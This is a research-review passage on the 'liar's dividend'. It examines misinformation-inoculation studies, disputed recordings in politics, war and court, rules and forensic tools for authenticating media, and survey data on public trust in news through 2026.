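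The campaigns show that a video lesson can reach millions of people cheaply and that some will remember it the next day. The two larger campaigns give a more believable estimate of the effect, a gain of 1% to 5% on one easy question. Because the videos taught viewers about rhetorical techniques, they offer little protection against a calm and convincing deepfake.

### What inoculated people share

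Someone can recognise a manipulative post and share it anyway, so Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues tested whether inoculation changes behaviour (*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, 2025). They ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter (now X) in 2021 and 2022, aimed at 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. Half were targeted with the emotional language video and half with a video about children's learning. The researchers then examined what people in both groups posted and reposted.

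Roozenbeek and colleagues found no meaningful change in how much angry or fearful language people used. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the posts with links in both groups led to unreliable websites. But Twitter blurred its advertising lists to protect users' privacy, and at most about 7.5% of the people on the researchers' lists could have seen a video. If the video had persuaded those people to share a fifth fewer unreliable links, the whole group's figure would have fallen only to about 0.463%. The researchers rightly say that their result doesn't show that the video had no effect.

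The first Twitter campaign also included a follow-up survey that showed people both manipulative and neutral posts, which the YouTube and Instagram studies did not do. The inoculated group was no better at telling the two apart, but only 68 people gave usable answers, far too few to draw a conclusion.

The researchers also showed how easily noisy field data can mislead. They compared posts from before and after the campaign began, over periods ranging from an hour to the whole study. Some periods showed statistically significant effects, others showed none, and a few effects pointed in opposite directions, so a team that looked at only one period could have reported a success or a failure.

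Even a perfect experiment might find little change in sharing. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that few people share misinformation, and that most who do seem to act from political loyalty or habit. A lesson can help only people who would otherwise share something false by mistake, and only if they see the false content before they forget the lesson. Most earlier field studies found either small, brief changes in sharing or none.

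One exception was a quiz in which people tried to spot trolls, accounts that pose as ordinary users to manipulate others. Those who took it reposted less content of every kind for a week. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that the quiz made people less certain about what was reliable and so more careful in general. That would slow the spread of genuine recordings as well as deepfakes.

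## Recorded cases in politics, war and court

Researchers can't randomly assign wars or political scandals, so evidence about denial when the stakes are real comes from individual incidents. It helps to compare them by what the recording showed, who called it fake, what settled the dispute, and whether calling it fake helped the person who did so. The last question is the hardest to answer because hardly anyone measures public opinion before and after a denial.

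### Gabon's New Year video

In 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo Ondimba, fell ill around the time of a trip to Saudi Arabia and disappeared from public view for weeks. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* describes his government's statements about his health as vague and sometimes contradictory. Critics began to claim the few pictures of him showed body doubles, according to Gizmodo. On 31 December he gave a New Year's address by video. His movements were stiff and his expressions odd.

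Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run for president against Bongo, argued that the video was a deepfake. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video that Helped Bring* (2019) reported that soldiers attempted a coup a week after the video's release, citing its strangeness as proof that something was wrong with the president. The coup failed. Forensic analysis has found no evidence of a deepfake, and MIT thinks makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery most likely explain how Bongo looked.

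Gizmodo says that false deepfake claims helped spark the coup, but this is hard to establish. The soldiers complained that something was wrong with Bongo, and a genuine video of a sick man would support that as well as a fake would. The rumours about body doubles also show that people didn't need AI to disbelieve pictures of him. The authorities censored Gabonese news sites that questioned his health, according to Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, so people had few independent sources.

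In this case, a rival doubted a recording that the government had released to reassure people, and he may have been sincere. Nobody was denying damaging evidence about himself, though the case is often cited as an early example of the liar's dividend.

### Politicians who denied real recordings

A case from Ghana fits the definition much better. In a video from the 2024 election campaign, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's candidate for vice-president, promised small-scale miners that the government would return the excavators it had seized. The video caused an outcry because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. His campaign team quickly said it was doctored.

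Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), writing for the human rights organisation WITNESS, describe how journalists tried to verify the footage. They compared several videos shot from different angles and heard the same words in each. The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign-language experts what the interpreter on stage had signed, but they gave different answers. The journalists then went to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic specialists who examine suspected fakes. Four teams reviewed the footage and found no evidence of AI manipulation, and the candidate's team had no reply.

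All four teams noted that no AI tool could yet fake a whole body from several angles with the lips, sound and hands in sync. That was good evidence that footage was real in 2024, but it gets weaker as generators improve. Evidence that several people independently filmed the same event should stay useful for longer.

The party lost the election, but the denial may still have helped. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false denials mainly preserved support within the politician's own party. No poll seems to have asked this candidate's supporters what they believed.

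Ghanaian politicians also learned to imitate fact-checkers. News outlets there publish short graphics with their logos, and they stamped forgeries of these "FAKE NEWS". Partisans then put the same stamp on genuine graphics they disliked. GHOne responded by adding audio of the politician's words to its graphics, which made denial harder while cloned voices were still fairly rare in Ghana.

Donald Trump has described the tactic openly. *“That's AI” (It Isn't)* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, quotes him as saying in 2025, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He had just dismissed an embarrassing video as AI, although his own press team had told reporters it was real. Later that year, Ontario premier Doug Ford ran an advertisement showing Ronald Reagan arguing for free trade. Trump called the footage "probably AI", but it came from the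 US National Archives. Both denials were easy to refute, but there is no sign that either harmed him.

### A real and a supposed deepfake in Sudan

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compared how people in Sudan's civil war reacted to a fake recording and to a false claim that real material was fake. The fake was an audio clip in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted it on X as genuine in March 2024, and the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated.

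The false claim came from Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician. In July 2023 he said that his opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording of a private conversation, and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed sorted the most-liked comments under each post by whether the commenter trusted its content.

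| | Gould's post | Ardol's post |
|---|---|---|
| What the post claimed | The recording was genuine | The recording was AI-generated |
| What was true | It was AI-generated | It was genuine |
| Comments analysed | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Most common reason for distrust | Suspicion of the source (37% of reasons) | Doubt that AI could have made it (35.2% of reasons) |

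Both posts were false, and most commenters rejected them. Ardol's denial seems to have failed almost completely, since only about two of the 105 comments accepted it. Some commenters pointed out that the recording had inside jokes and voices talking over one another, which they thought AI couldn't yet produce. Others said Ardol wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking him.

The 82.1% figure makes the reaction to the fake look more reassuring than it was. Only 10.3% of the reasons people gave for distrusting Gould's post concerned fakery. Another 16.4% came from people who seemed to accept the recording as real but objected to how Gould presented it, for example by arguing that the army was right to use the buildings. They count as distrusting the post even though the fake had apparently fooled them. Mohamed concludes that political loyalty and the source's reputation influenced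 people more than any skill at detecting AI, and that a fake from a source they liked might have convinced more of them.

Comments are a poor substitute for a survey because people who comment are probably more political than those who only read, and the most-liked comments show what a particular crowd approves of. The study also covers only two posts, so it can't separate the effect of a denial from the other differences between Gould and Ardol. It does show that people with little access to detection tools can reject an obvious lie when the liar has a bad reputation.

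In a larger deception early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. When videos of him appeared, they said the videos showed a double, a twin or a humanoid robot, or were AI fakes. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, 52.6% thought the video was real, and the other 47.4% either disbelieved it or weren't sure.

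This is the clearest recorded success for a false claim of fakery, because somebody asked people what they believed. The claim succeeded with a story that many people wanted to be true and that well-known politicians had endorsed. But AI was only one of several explanations offered, and some of the doubters might have accepted the explanation involving a twin instead.

### Real footage that audiences rejected

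Ordinary viewers can call a genuine recording fake without a politician prompting them. Federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. A few days later, The News Movement published a video its crew had filmed on 13 January. It showed Pretti kicking out the taillight of a federal vehicle before agents wrestled him to the ground. Biesecker and Bedayn (2026) also reported the incident in *11 days before he was shot and killed by ICE, Alex Pretti*.

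Trump and his supporters shared the video as proof that Pretti had been violent. Many opponents replied that it was AI-generated, thinking they were resisting misinformation. The Present Age's essay quotes about a dozen of them, including one who wrote, "We don't need them to have fake evidence."

The evidence that the video was real was unusually good. A local lawyer had filmed the same confrontation separately, and the BBC found a 97% match using facial recognition software. Snopes also judged the footage real and reported that Pretti's family and their lawyer had confirmed it. The family's confirmation should count for a lot because the video hurt his reputation.

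Nobody has measured how many viewers rejected the video or whether they changed their minds, and a dozen angry comments can't show how common the reaction was. The essay argues that the liar's dividend, once a strategy of the powerful, has become a public habit. It may be right about these commenters, but many Americans were already rejecting real clips they didn't like in 2020.

In March 2026, during the war between Israel and Iran, a false rumour spread that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died. After he gave a televised briefing on 12 March, people said it was AI-generated and shared a screenshot in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reports that he had five fingers on each hand throughout the briefing.

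Netanyahu posted a video from a café on 15 March, holding up both hands to show his fingers. Sceptics said that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. He posted another video the next day, and they said his ring vanished partway through. On 17 March he appeared with the US ambassador and joked about his fingers again.

Fact-checkers settled the matter mostly with ordinary evidence. The café published its own photographs of the visit, its interior matched a video from September 2025, and an analysis showed that the date on the screen was in 2026. Software was less decisive, as the detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the café video, but an analysis by two researchers at Northwestern University gave mixed results.

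Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" across six platforms in nine days. The count shows how far the rumour travelled, but it doesn't measure how many people believed it, because it would include posts that mocked or denied it. The accusation caused Netanyahu a good deal of trouble in the middle of a war. It may also have helped Iran, whose Revolutionary Guards vowed to kill him if he was still alive.

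The six fingers count against the idea that familiarity protects people. Early image generators often drew hands badly, and lessons taught people to look for this. People who had learned the rule applied it to a blurry frame of a genuine broadcast and wrongly concluded that the footage was AI-generated. According to the fact-checking organisation BOOM, X's chatbot, Grok, told users the same thing and cited the fingers as evidence, so checking with it would have made someone surer of the mistake.

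Ordinary editing can also make viewers suspect a deepfake. After viewers called a video of Trump a deepfake in September 2025, the forensics expert Hany Farid traced its glitches to morph cuts, which smooth the join between two clips. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* reports that Grok first said the video could be fake, then changed its answer and cited Farid.

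Genuine suspicions about AI also had some basis in the Iran war. The previous autumn, Citizen Lab had found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), its researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive shows that the risk "cuts both ways". A government that uses synthetic media gives its enemies a reason to doubt its real videos.

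Access to the tools can discredit authentic evidence even when nobody means to deceive. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, gave two examples at the launch of the Red Cross federation's World Disasters Report (WITNESS (2026)). In the first, someone makes a playful AI picture of a real protest, others share it as real, and people who learn it's fake conclude that the protest never happened. In the second, someone uses AI to sharpen a real photograph, a detector flags it, and people who dislike what the photograph shows use the result to dismiss it.

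Something close to his second example happened after Pretti's death. A person ran a blurry frame of the shooting through an AI enhancement tool. The resulting image showed one agent without a head and appeared to show a gun in Pretti's hand. It went viral as evidence, but the original videos showed that an agent had already disarmed him.

### Macron's remarks on the French riots

Riots and looting broke out in Paris and other French cities on 17 October 2026, after protests over living costs. Trump and others blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. Four days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained about foreign manipulation and said, "We’ve seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." He didn't say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants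 for riots* (2026).

At least some such images existed. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) describes AI-generated pictures that people shared as evidence of an attack on an elderly couple. One post had more than three million views by 19 October, when the Paris prosecutor's office said it had no information to support the story. Macron may well have been right about every image he had in mind, so this is not a proven case of a false denial.

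But the violence was also real, and journalists had recorded plenty of it. A viewer who heard Macron couldn't tell whether he was disputing the images of the couple, those of a burning car, or both. His remark resembled the general warnings tested by Ternovski and colleagues, which made people doubt a genuine video about as much as a fake one. Nobody seems to have measured whether his remark had that effect in France.

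*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that officials who call images fake should name the clip, give a method others can repeat, and correct themselves if they are wrong. Meeting this sensible standard would have been little trouble for Macron if he was right, and it would have made his warning more useful, because people would have known which pictures to ignore.

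### How often a suspected fake is real

WITNESS has published the nearest thing to a regular count. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that in 2024 a third of the cases that reached WITNESS's response force involved politicians who falsely called real material AI-generated. Gregory gave the same fraction in March 2026, but for a wider group of cases that included plausible deniability, in which people deny an event happened and leave others to prove it. The two figures therefore can't show whether false denials have become more or less common.

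They also don't mean that a third of all suspected fakes are real, because the force takes hard cases that local journalists and activists couldn't resolve, and learns of a false denial only if someone asks for help. Over the same period, the amount of synthetic material grew quickly. Gregory thinks AI-generated content may now make up most of what fact-checkers deal with in the Middle East conflicts.

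WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* says that the force got no reliable detection result in 36% of its cases, because the recordings were poor or the tools had learned from unrepresentative data. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, Gregory describes a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians, and says the force was "unable to prove whether it was real or false".

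If that recording was genuine, the leader escaped blame for it and will not appear in any list of false denials. Successful false denials are recorded as unresolved cases or as fakes. Denials that fail at once are also easy to miss, because reporters have little reason to cover a claim that nobody believes. Reporters tend to cover cases where the denial is plausible enough to need experts and the evidence is good enough for the experts to refute it. A collection of these cases will make verification look more successful than it is.

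The cases also lack a proper comparison. Nixon denied the Watergate cover-up without AI, and people accused of computer crimes have long claimed that somebody else put the files on their machines. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) treats the liar's dividend as an extension of this "Trojan horse" defence. Measuring what generative AI has added would require knowing what Ardol or the Ghanaian candidate would have said without it, and how many people would have believed them. A flat denial might have worked nearly as well, as it did in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues.

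### How judges have answered

A politician who denies a recording can ignore further questions, as the Ghanaian campaign did. A judge can insist on an answer and can punish a lie. Some simple algebra shows why that matters. Suppose a false denial brings a gain G if it stands and a loss L if somebody exposes it, and the chance of exposure is r. On average, lying pays when:

(1 − r)G > rL, or r < G / (G + L)

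If a politician's supporters easily forgive a failed denial, L, the loss from exposure, might be only a tenth of G, the gain from a successful lie. Lying would then be worthwhile unless r, the chance of exposure, was above 91%. If L were three times G, lying would be worthwhile only when r was below 25%. Court procedure can raise L, and better records of where a file came from can raise r. Either would reduce q, the share of guilty people who deny.

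The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit against Tesla over a fatal crash. The family's case relied partly on videos of Elon Musk praising Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla refused to rule out that some of the clips were deepfakes (Fortune, 2023). Judge Evette Pennypacker called this "deeply troubling". She wrote that accepting Tesla's position would let famous people say what they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake".

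The judge ordered Musk to testify under oath about which statements were his. This was much cheaper than a forensic examination of every clip. Tesla's lawyers had said only that the videos might be fake, and the order would make the one person who knew give a definite answer, at the risk of a perjury charge if he lied.

Criminal defendants have a right to stay silent, so a court can't make them say whether a recording is real. Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and his lawyer suggested that some of the video evidence might be deepfaked. The prosecution had other evidence, including testimony from Reffitt's son, and the jury convicted him on every count in March 2022. We can't tell from the verdict what the jurors thought of the deepfake argument, but they had little need to rely on any single video.

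In May 2023, NPR reported that courts weren't accepting claims that real videos were fake. This was true of the cases it described, but court rulings don't cover every such claim. If a prosecutor drops a charge, or a family accepts a smaller settlement, because a video would be expensive to authenticate, no judge rules on whether the video is real.

### Rules for challenging a recording

A party that offers a recording in a US federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is. A witness who was there can usually provide that evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has discussed deepfakes at six meetings in a row and has drafted a new Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party that calls an item a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding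 that it is one. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

The committee hasn't approved the draft. In 2025 it saw little need to seek public comments yet and kept the text ready for quick use if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the committee planned to study deepfakes further at its next meeting. Its decision to wait suggests that federal judges hadn't yet seen many serious disputes of this kind.

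A separate proposal, Rule 707, would apply to evidence acknowledged to be machine-generated. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. Proskauer, a law firm, notes widespread concern about the rule's scope, and in June 2026 the judges' Standing Committee sent it back for revision. The rule could still affect cases in which someone claims that real evidence is fake, because a deepfake detector's result is also machine-generated evidence. Without some such rule, a lawyer might give a jury a score from a free website without establishing that it is reliable.

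No chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet decided a deepfake objection, but the court already depends on videos from social media. It used them in its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. Dashti proposes a three-step procedure for handling such objections. First, the party offering a piece of evidence would explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it, in more detail if the case depends on it. Second, the objector would have to give a concrete reason, such as a watermark from an AI generator or an upload history that contradicts the official account. Third, if the reason was specific enough, the judges would choose a proportionate response, such as ordering disclosure, hearing an expert or giving the evidence less weight.

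The court's statute forbids any rule that makes the accused prove their innocence. Dashti thinks the proposal complies with this, and compares it to an existing rule that defendants must give notice of an alibi. If an objection to an item failed, the item would gain no special status. The prosecution would have to meet the same threshold to challenge a defence video.

Dashti sets a lower threshold than the American draft, which requires actual evidence of a deepfake. A lower threshold lets more false denials through, but a high one could hurt honest people who can't afford experts. An innocent defendant may know that a clip is fake but be unable to show it, especially if the prosecution holds the only original file. Dashti therefore argues that judges shouldn't reject an objection as too vague when the other side controls the material needed to make it specific.

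### What provenance records and watermarks can settle

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is an invisible signal that a generator adds to its output. Gregory says that such watermarks expose much of the synthetic material from the Iran conflict. Ali tested OpenAI's watermark checker on 200 real photographs and on 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generator that people had posted on X between 21 and 28 April 2026. The checker found the watermark in 36 of the synthetic images and in none of the real ones. With only 200 real photographs tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1.8%.

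A watermark is therefore strong evidence that an image is synthetic, and it could vindicate someone who truthfully calls an image fake. It does much less to expose someone who falsely calls a real image fake, because a missing watermark proves little. The first watermarked images in Ali's sample appeared on 25 April, and of the 55 images posted from that day on, 36 had the mark. At that rate, a real photograph would be about three times as likely to lack a watermark as an image from this generator would be. But a liar can say that the image came from a different generator, perhaps an open-source one that adds no watermark. European rules that began to apply in August 2026 require many providers to mark synthetic output, but they will help only with tools whose providers comply.

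Someone defending an authentic recording needs a record of the file's history that starts with the camera. Under the C2PA standard, a device can sign a file when it records it, and editing software can add each later change. Gregory recommends that humanitarian organisations use such records to answer false claims with proof. Dashti points out that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the attached statements. It doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy or that the event happened as it appears, and a camera can validly sign footage of a staged scene.

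These records also tend to disappear before a dispute begins. Every C2PA check in Ali's sample came back negative, because X removes the data when users upload a file. Witnesses in a war may have phones too old to record the data, or may send a video through a messaging app that removes it. Dashti argues that courts should normally treat a missing record as neutral. If judges or audiences came to expect a record, liars would have a new excuse to deny real evidence that lacks one, and people with the most important evidence would often be the least able to provide one.

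When there is no record, people use detection software. Gregory puts its accuracy at 85% to 90% in the best conditions, with clear files and major languages. That is about as accurate as the hypothetical check in the theory section, which undid most of the damage done by a denial. But that calculation was for a single check that nobody could choose based on its result.

Someone who wants to discredit a real picture can try several detectors and publish only the result that helps. In Ali's data, this could have worked for 28% of the real photographs, which at least one of his five detection methods wrongly flagged as synthetic. The two least reliable methods flagged 19% and 11%. When he required two methods to agree, false alarms fell to 2%, and the combination still caught 91.5% of the synthetic images. All of the real photographs were at least 12 years old, so the rates for pictures from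 current phones may differ. Courts and newsrooms could remove most of the advantage of picking results by asking anyone who cites a detector to disclose every other test they ran.

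## Surveys and pooled ratings of public trust

To tell whether a whole population has become more distrustful, researchers need to know how much people doubted true reports before generative AI tools were common, and pollsters need to have repeated the same survey questions since. A few disputed recordings can't show a change across a population.

### Doubt before the tools spread

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true and false news. They last searched for studies in March 2024, so the experiments predate the current video generators. Nearly all the experiments used headlines, sometimes with a picture, and most of the false items were claims that fact-checkers had refuted.

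On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. If the ratings form bell curves, a random true item would get a higher rating than a random false one about 79% of the time.

People were also slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), they rated false news 0.36 on average, which was 0.36 too high, and true news 0.60, which was 0.40 too low. Across all the studies, this lean towards suspicion was 0.32 standard deviations. Higham and colleagues warned that researchers can confuse suspicion with skill when they use average ratings, but Pfänder and Altay found the same two results using d′ and c, which measure skill and suspicion separately, in the studies for which they had individual answers.

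The choice of false items may explain some of the suspicion. Three of the papers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, instead of taking false ones from fact-checking sites. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and tended to believe too much. Fact-checkers may tend to pick claims that are easy to recognise as false, which would make people look better at rejecting falsehoods than they are.

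People were already rejecting a good deal of true news before they could generate a video at home, so a researcher who finds people rejecting true news today can't assume that AI caused it.

### News that people don't want to believe

People's tendency to disbelieve news depended heavily on politics. Pfänder and Altay found no clear tendency in either direction (−0.20) when news suited participants' political views, but a tendency towards disbelief (0.58) when it didn't. Participants were about equally good at telling true news from false in both cases.

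In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng measure myside bias as the difference between a person's thresholds for accepting unwelcome and welcome information. Suppose a voter accepts 84% of true reports and 50% of false ones that help their party, but only 50% of true reports and 16% of false ones that hurt it. They are equally good at telling true from false for both kinds of report (d′ = 1), but they reject half of the true reports that hurt their party and only 16% of those that help it.

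In *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, the same three psychologists conclude that people disbelieve unwelcome true information much more strongly than they believe welcome falsehoods. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found a similar pattern for politicians' statements. Political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on whether people believed a statement, but only about 0.08 on how well they told true statements from false ones.

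This helps explain why false denials work best on a politician's own supporters, who already need little reason to reject damaging reports about their side. Careful thinking may not remove this bias. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes pooled data from 31 American experiments from 2006 to 2023. People with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were also more biased towards their own party.

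### Trust in news since 2016

For ten years, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people how much they trust the information they get from different sources. The table gives the share of US adults who answered "a lot" or "some", as published in Pew's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026).

| Date of survey | National news | Democrats | Republicans | Local news | Social media sites |
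|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 76% | 83% | 70% | 82% | 34% |
| June 2021 | 58% | 78% | 35% | 75% | 27% |
| August 2022 | 61% | 77% | 42% | 71% | 33% |
| September 2024 | 59% | 78% | 40% | 74% | 37% |
| March 2025 | 67% | 81% | 53% | 80% | 41% |
| September 2025 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 70% | 37% |
| September 2026 | 62% | 73% | 50% | 75% | 38% |

(The party columns refer to national news and include people who lean towards each party.)

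Image generators began to reach the public in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT was released that November. By then, trust in national news had fallen 15 points since 2016. Four years later, it was about the same as in August 2022, while trust in information from social media, where people are most likely to come across synthetic clips, had risen from 33% to 38%.

Changes of government make the series harder to interpret. Republicans' trust in national news rose by 13 points between September 2024 and March 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office. Bauder of the Associated Press reported that a Pew researcher found it hard to say how much of this was due to the new administration. The period from August 2022 to September 2024 avoids the problem, because Joe Biden was president throughout. Trust in national news hardly changed in either party during those two years, although generative tools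 became widely known. Good video generators came later, but trust rose from 56% to 62% in the year after OpenAI launched its Sora app in autumn 2025.

The polling company Gallup asks a more demanding question, how much Americans trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Between 68% and 72% had at least a fair amount of trust in the 1970s, and 53% did in 1997, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* gives 32% for both 2016 and 2023. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 28% in 2025 and recovered to 33% in 2026. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes most of that recovery to Republicans.

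Pew's latest figure for trust is almost twice Gallup's, although both organisations published their results in September 2026. People can get useful information from a newspaper without thinking it reports everything fully and fairly, so the level of trust in any one survey means little, and only changes within a series are informative. In both series, most of the decline came before generative AI tools were publicly available.

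Trust has not recovered in every survey series. YouGov (2026) has asked Americans about dozens of named outlets every year since 2022, and found that trust in many of them had declined, though the most and least trusted outlets were largely the same. If people had come to distrust everything equally, the differences between outlets should have shrunk.

These figures don't rule out a small effect. Generative tools could have lowered trust by a few points while something else raised it by as much. But the collapse in trust that some of the theorists feared would be hard to hide, and the figures show no sign of one.

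### Worry about telling real from fake

Worry does seem to have increased. The security company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The share who said they could no longer tell what is real from what is AI-generated rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026). The rise is too large to be sampling error, but Malwarebytes sells protection against online fraud and benefits from alarming results.

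Other surveys differ widely on how confident Americans are that they can recognize AI-generated content. In 2025 Pew found that only 12% felt confident they could tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*. O'Rourke (2026), in *Can You Identify AI Content?*, reports a survey by the technology site CNET in which 44% of American social media users were confident. In November 2025, 71% of Americans felt confident spotting AI-generated videos, according to Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*.

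Much of this spread probably comes from the wording. Verasight asked only about videos and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat confident". Counting only those who were "completely confident" would have given 11%. Someone comparing two of these surveys could therefore mistake a difference in wording for a steep rise or fall in confidence.

Growing worry may also be justified. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Das finds that Americans identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. People who say they can't tell whether an image is AI-generated are increasingly right, and saying so doesn't mean they reject authentic pictures.

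Trust can also fall without any increase in worry. VERA Files (2026), a Philippine fact-checking organisation, describes the latest Philippine results from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, an annual survey of news audiences in dozens of countries. Overall trust in news fell to 28%, but the share of people concerned about what is real and fake online barely changed, from 67% to 66%. Trust in most individual news brands moved by no more than about three points, and their scores clustered between the high 50s and mid-60s. Filipinos seem to have lost much more trust in the news in general than in individual outlets.

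### What people do when they are unsure

Surveys that directly cover doubtful images and videos are recent, and no comparable series seems to exist from before generative AI tools. For ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*, YouGov asked more than a thousand Americans about online material that might be AI-generated. More than 60% came across something they were unsure of at least several times a week. When unsure, they were six times more likely to assume it was fake than real, Government Technology reports.

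If most of that material is authentic, this habit would produce many false alarms. But people don't seem to behave this way when researchers show them clips. In the test by Xue and colleagues, participants called about 49% of the clips fake, close to the true share of 50%. Either people exaggerate their suspicion in surveys, or they judge more carefully when asked for a verdict than they do while scrolling.

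People's accounts of how they handle their doubts are only partly reassuring. In the CNET survey, 72% of social media users said they took steps to check images and videos. Most looked for visual flaws such as distorted hands or odd shadows (60% of all users), the method that misled people about Netanyahu's fingers. Only 25% searched for the item elsewhere online, and 5% used detection software. Another 25% did nothing. In the YouGov survey, just over half said they turned to other online sources, and nearly a quarter said they ignored the item.

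People who can tell true information from false don't always use that ability when deciding what to share. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American partisans judged the accuracy of political information well, yet were as likely to say they would share false information as true. They were also more reluctant to share information than to believe it, but this caution didn't make their choices more accurate.

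### Other reasons for distrust

Low trust in the news is part of a wider loss of confidence. Gallup's measure of average confidence in American institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row (Saad, 2026, *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*). The slump had therefore begun by 2022, when few people had used a generative AI tool.

Trust in information from the US government has fallen more recently. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026. Since 2024, the share who strongly trusted federal information had fallen from 26% to 16% for health care, from 25% to 15% for jobs and unemployment, and from 22% to 13% for elections and politics. The similar falls across subjects suggest that people changed their minds about the government itself, since fake videos have no obvious connection with employment statistics. Trust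 in national news rose slightly over roughly the same period, so Americans weren't becoming suspicious of all information.

The same poll found that 37% of Americans had difficulty knowing whether information about election candidates was true. Slightly more, 43%, had difficulty knowing whether the candidates' own statements were true, a problem that existed long before deepfakes.

Changes in where people get their news could also raise suspicion. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the lean towards disbelief was 0.23 for plain headlines and about 0.45 for headlines with a picture. The two kinds of headline came from different studies, so the picture may not explain the difference. If it does, people who move from newspapers to social media could start doubting more true stories even if their character and the number of fakes stay the same.

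News coverage of AI fakes is the hardest of these influences to separate from the tools, because both have grown together. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who had heard of AI chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026, but that only a quarter or less used them to create or edit images or videos. Most people's idea of what the tools can do must therefore come from the news, other people or the clips they see. If distrust did rise, publicity might be responsible even if using the tools had no effect. Short-term experiments support this possibility, since both warnings about deepfakes and ordinary coverage of misinformation lowered belief in authentic items.

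### Age groups and countries

If using generative tools caused distrust, younger adults should be more distrustful than older ones, because they use AI more. The evidence is mixed. In September 2026, 60% of Americans under 30 trusted national news, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over. But 52% of the younger group trusted information from social media, compared with 25% of the older group. Trust in national news had risen since September 2025 by nine percentage points in the younger group and eight in the older group.

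The age gap in trust in national news also depends on party. Among Democrats, 65% of adults under 30 trusted national news, compared with 86% of those aged 65 and over. Among Republicans, the figure was 54% in both age groups. It would be odd for generative AI tools to affect only young Democrats, so they are probably not the main reason for the gap.

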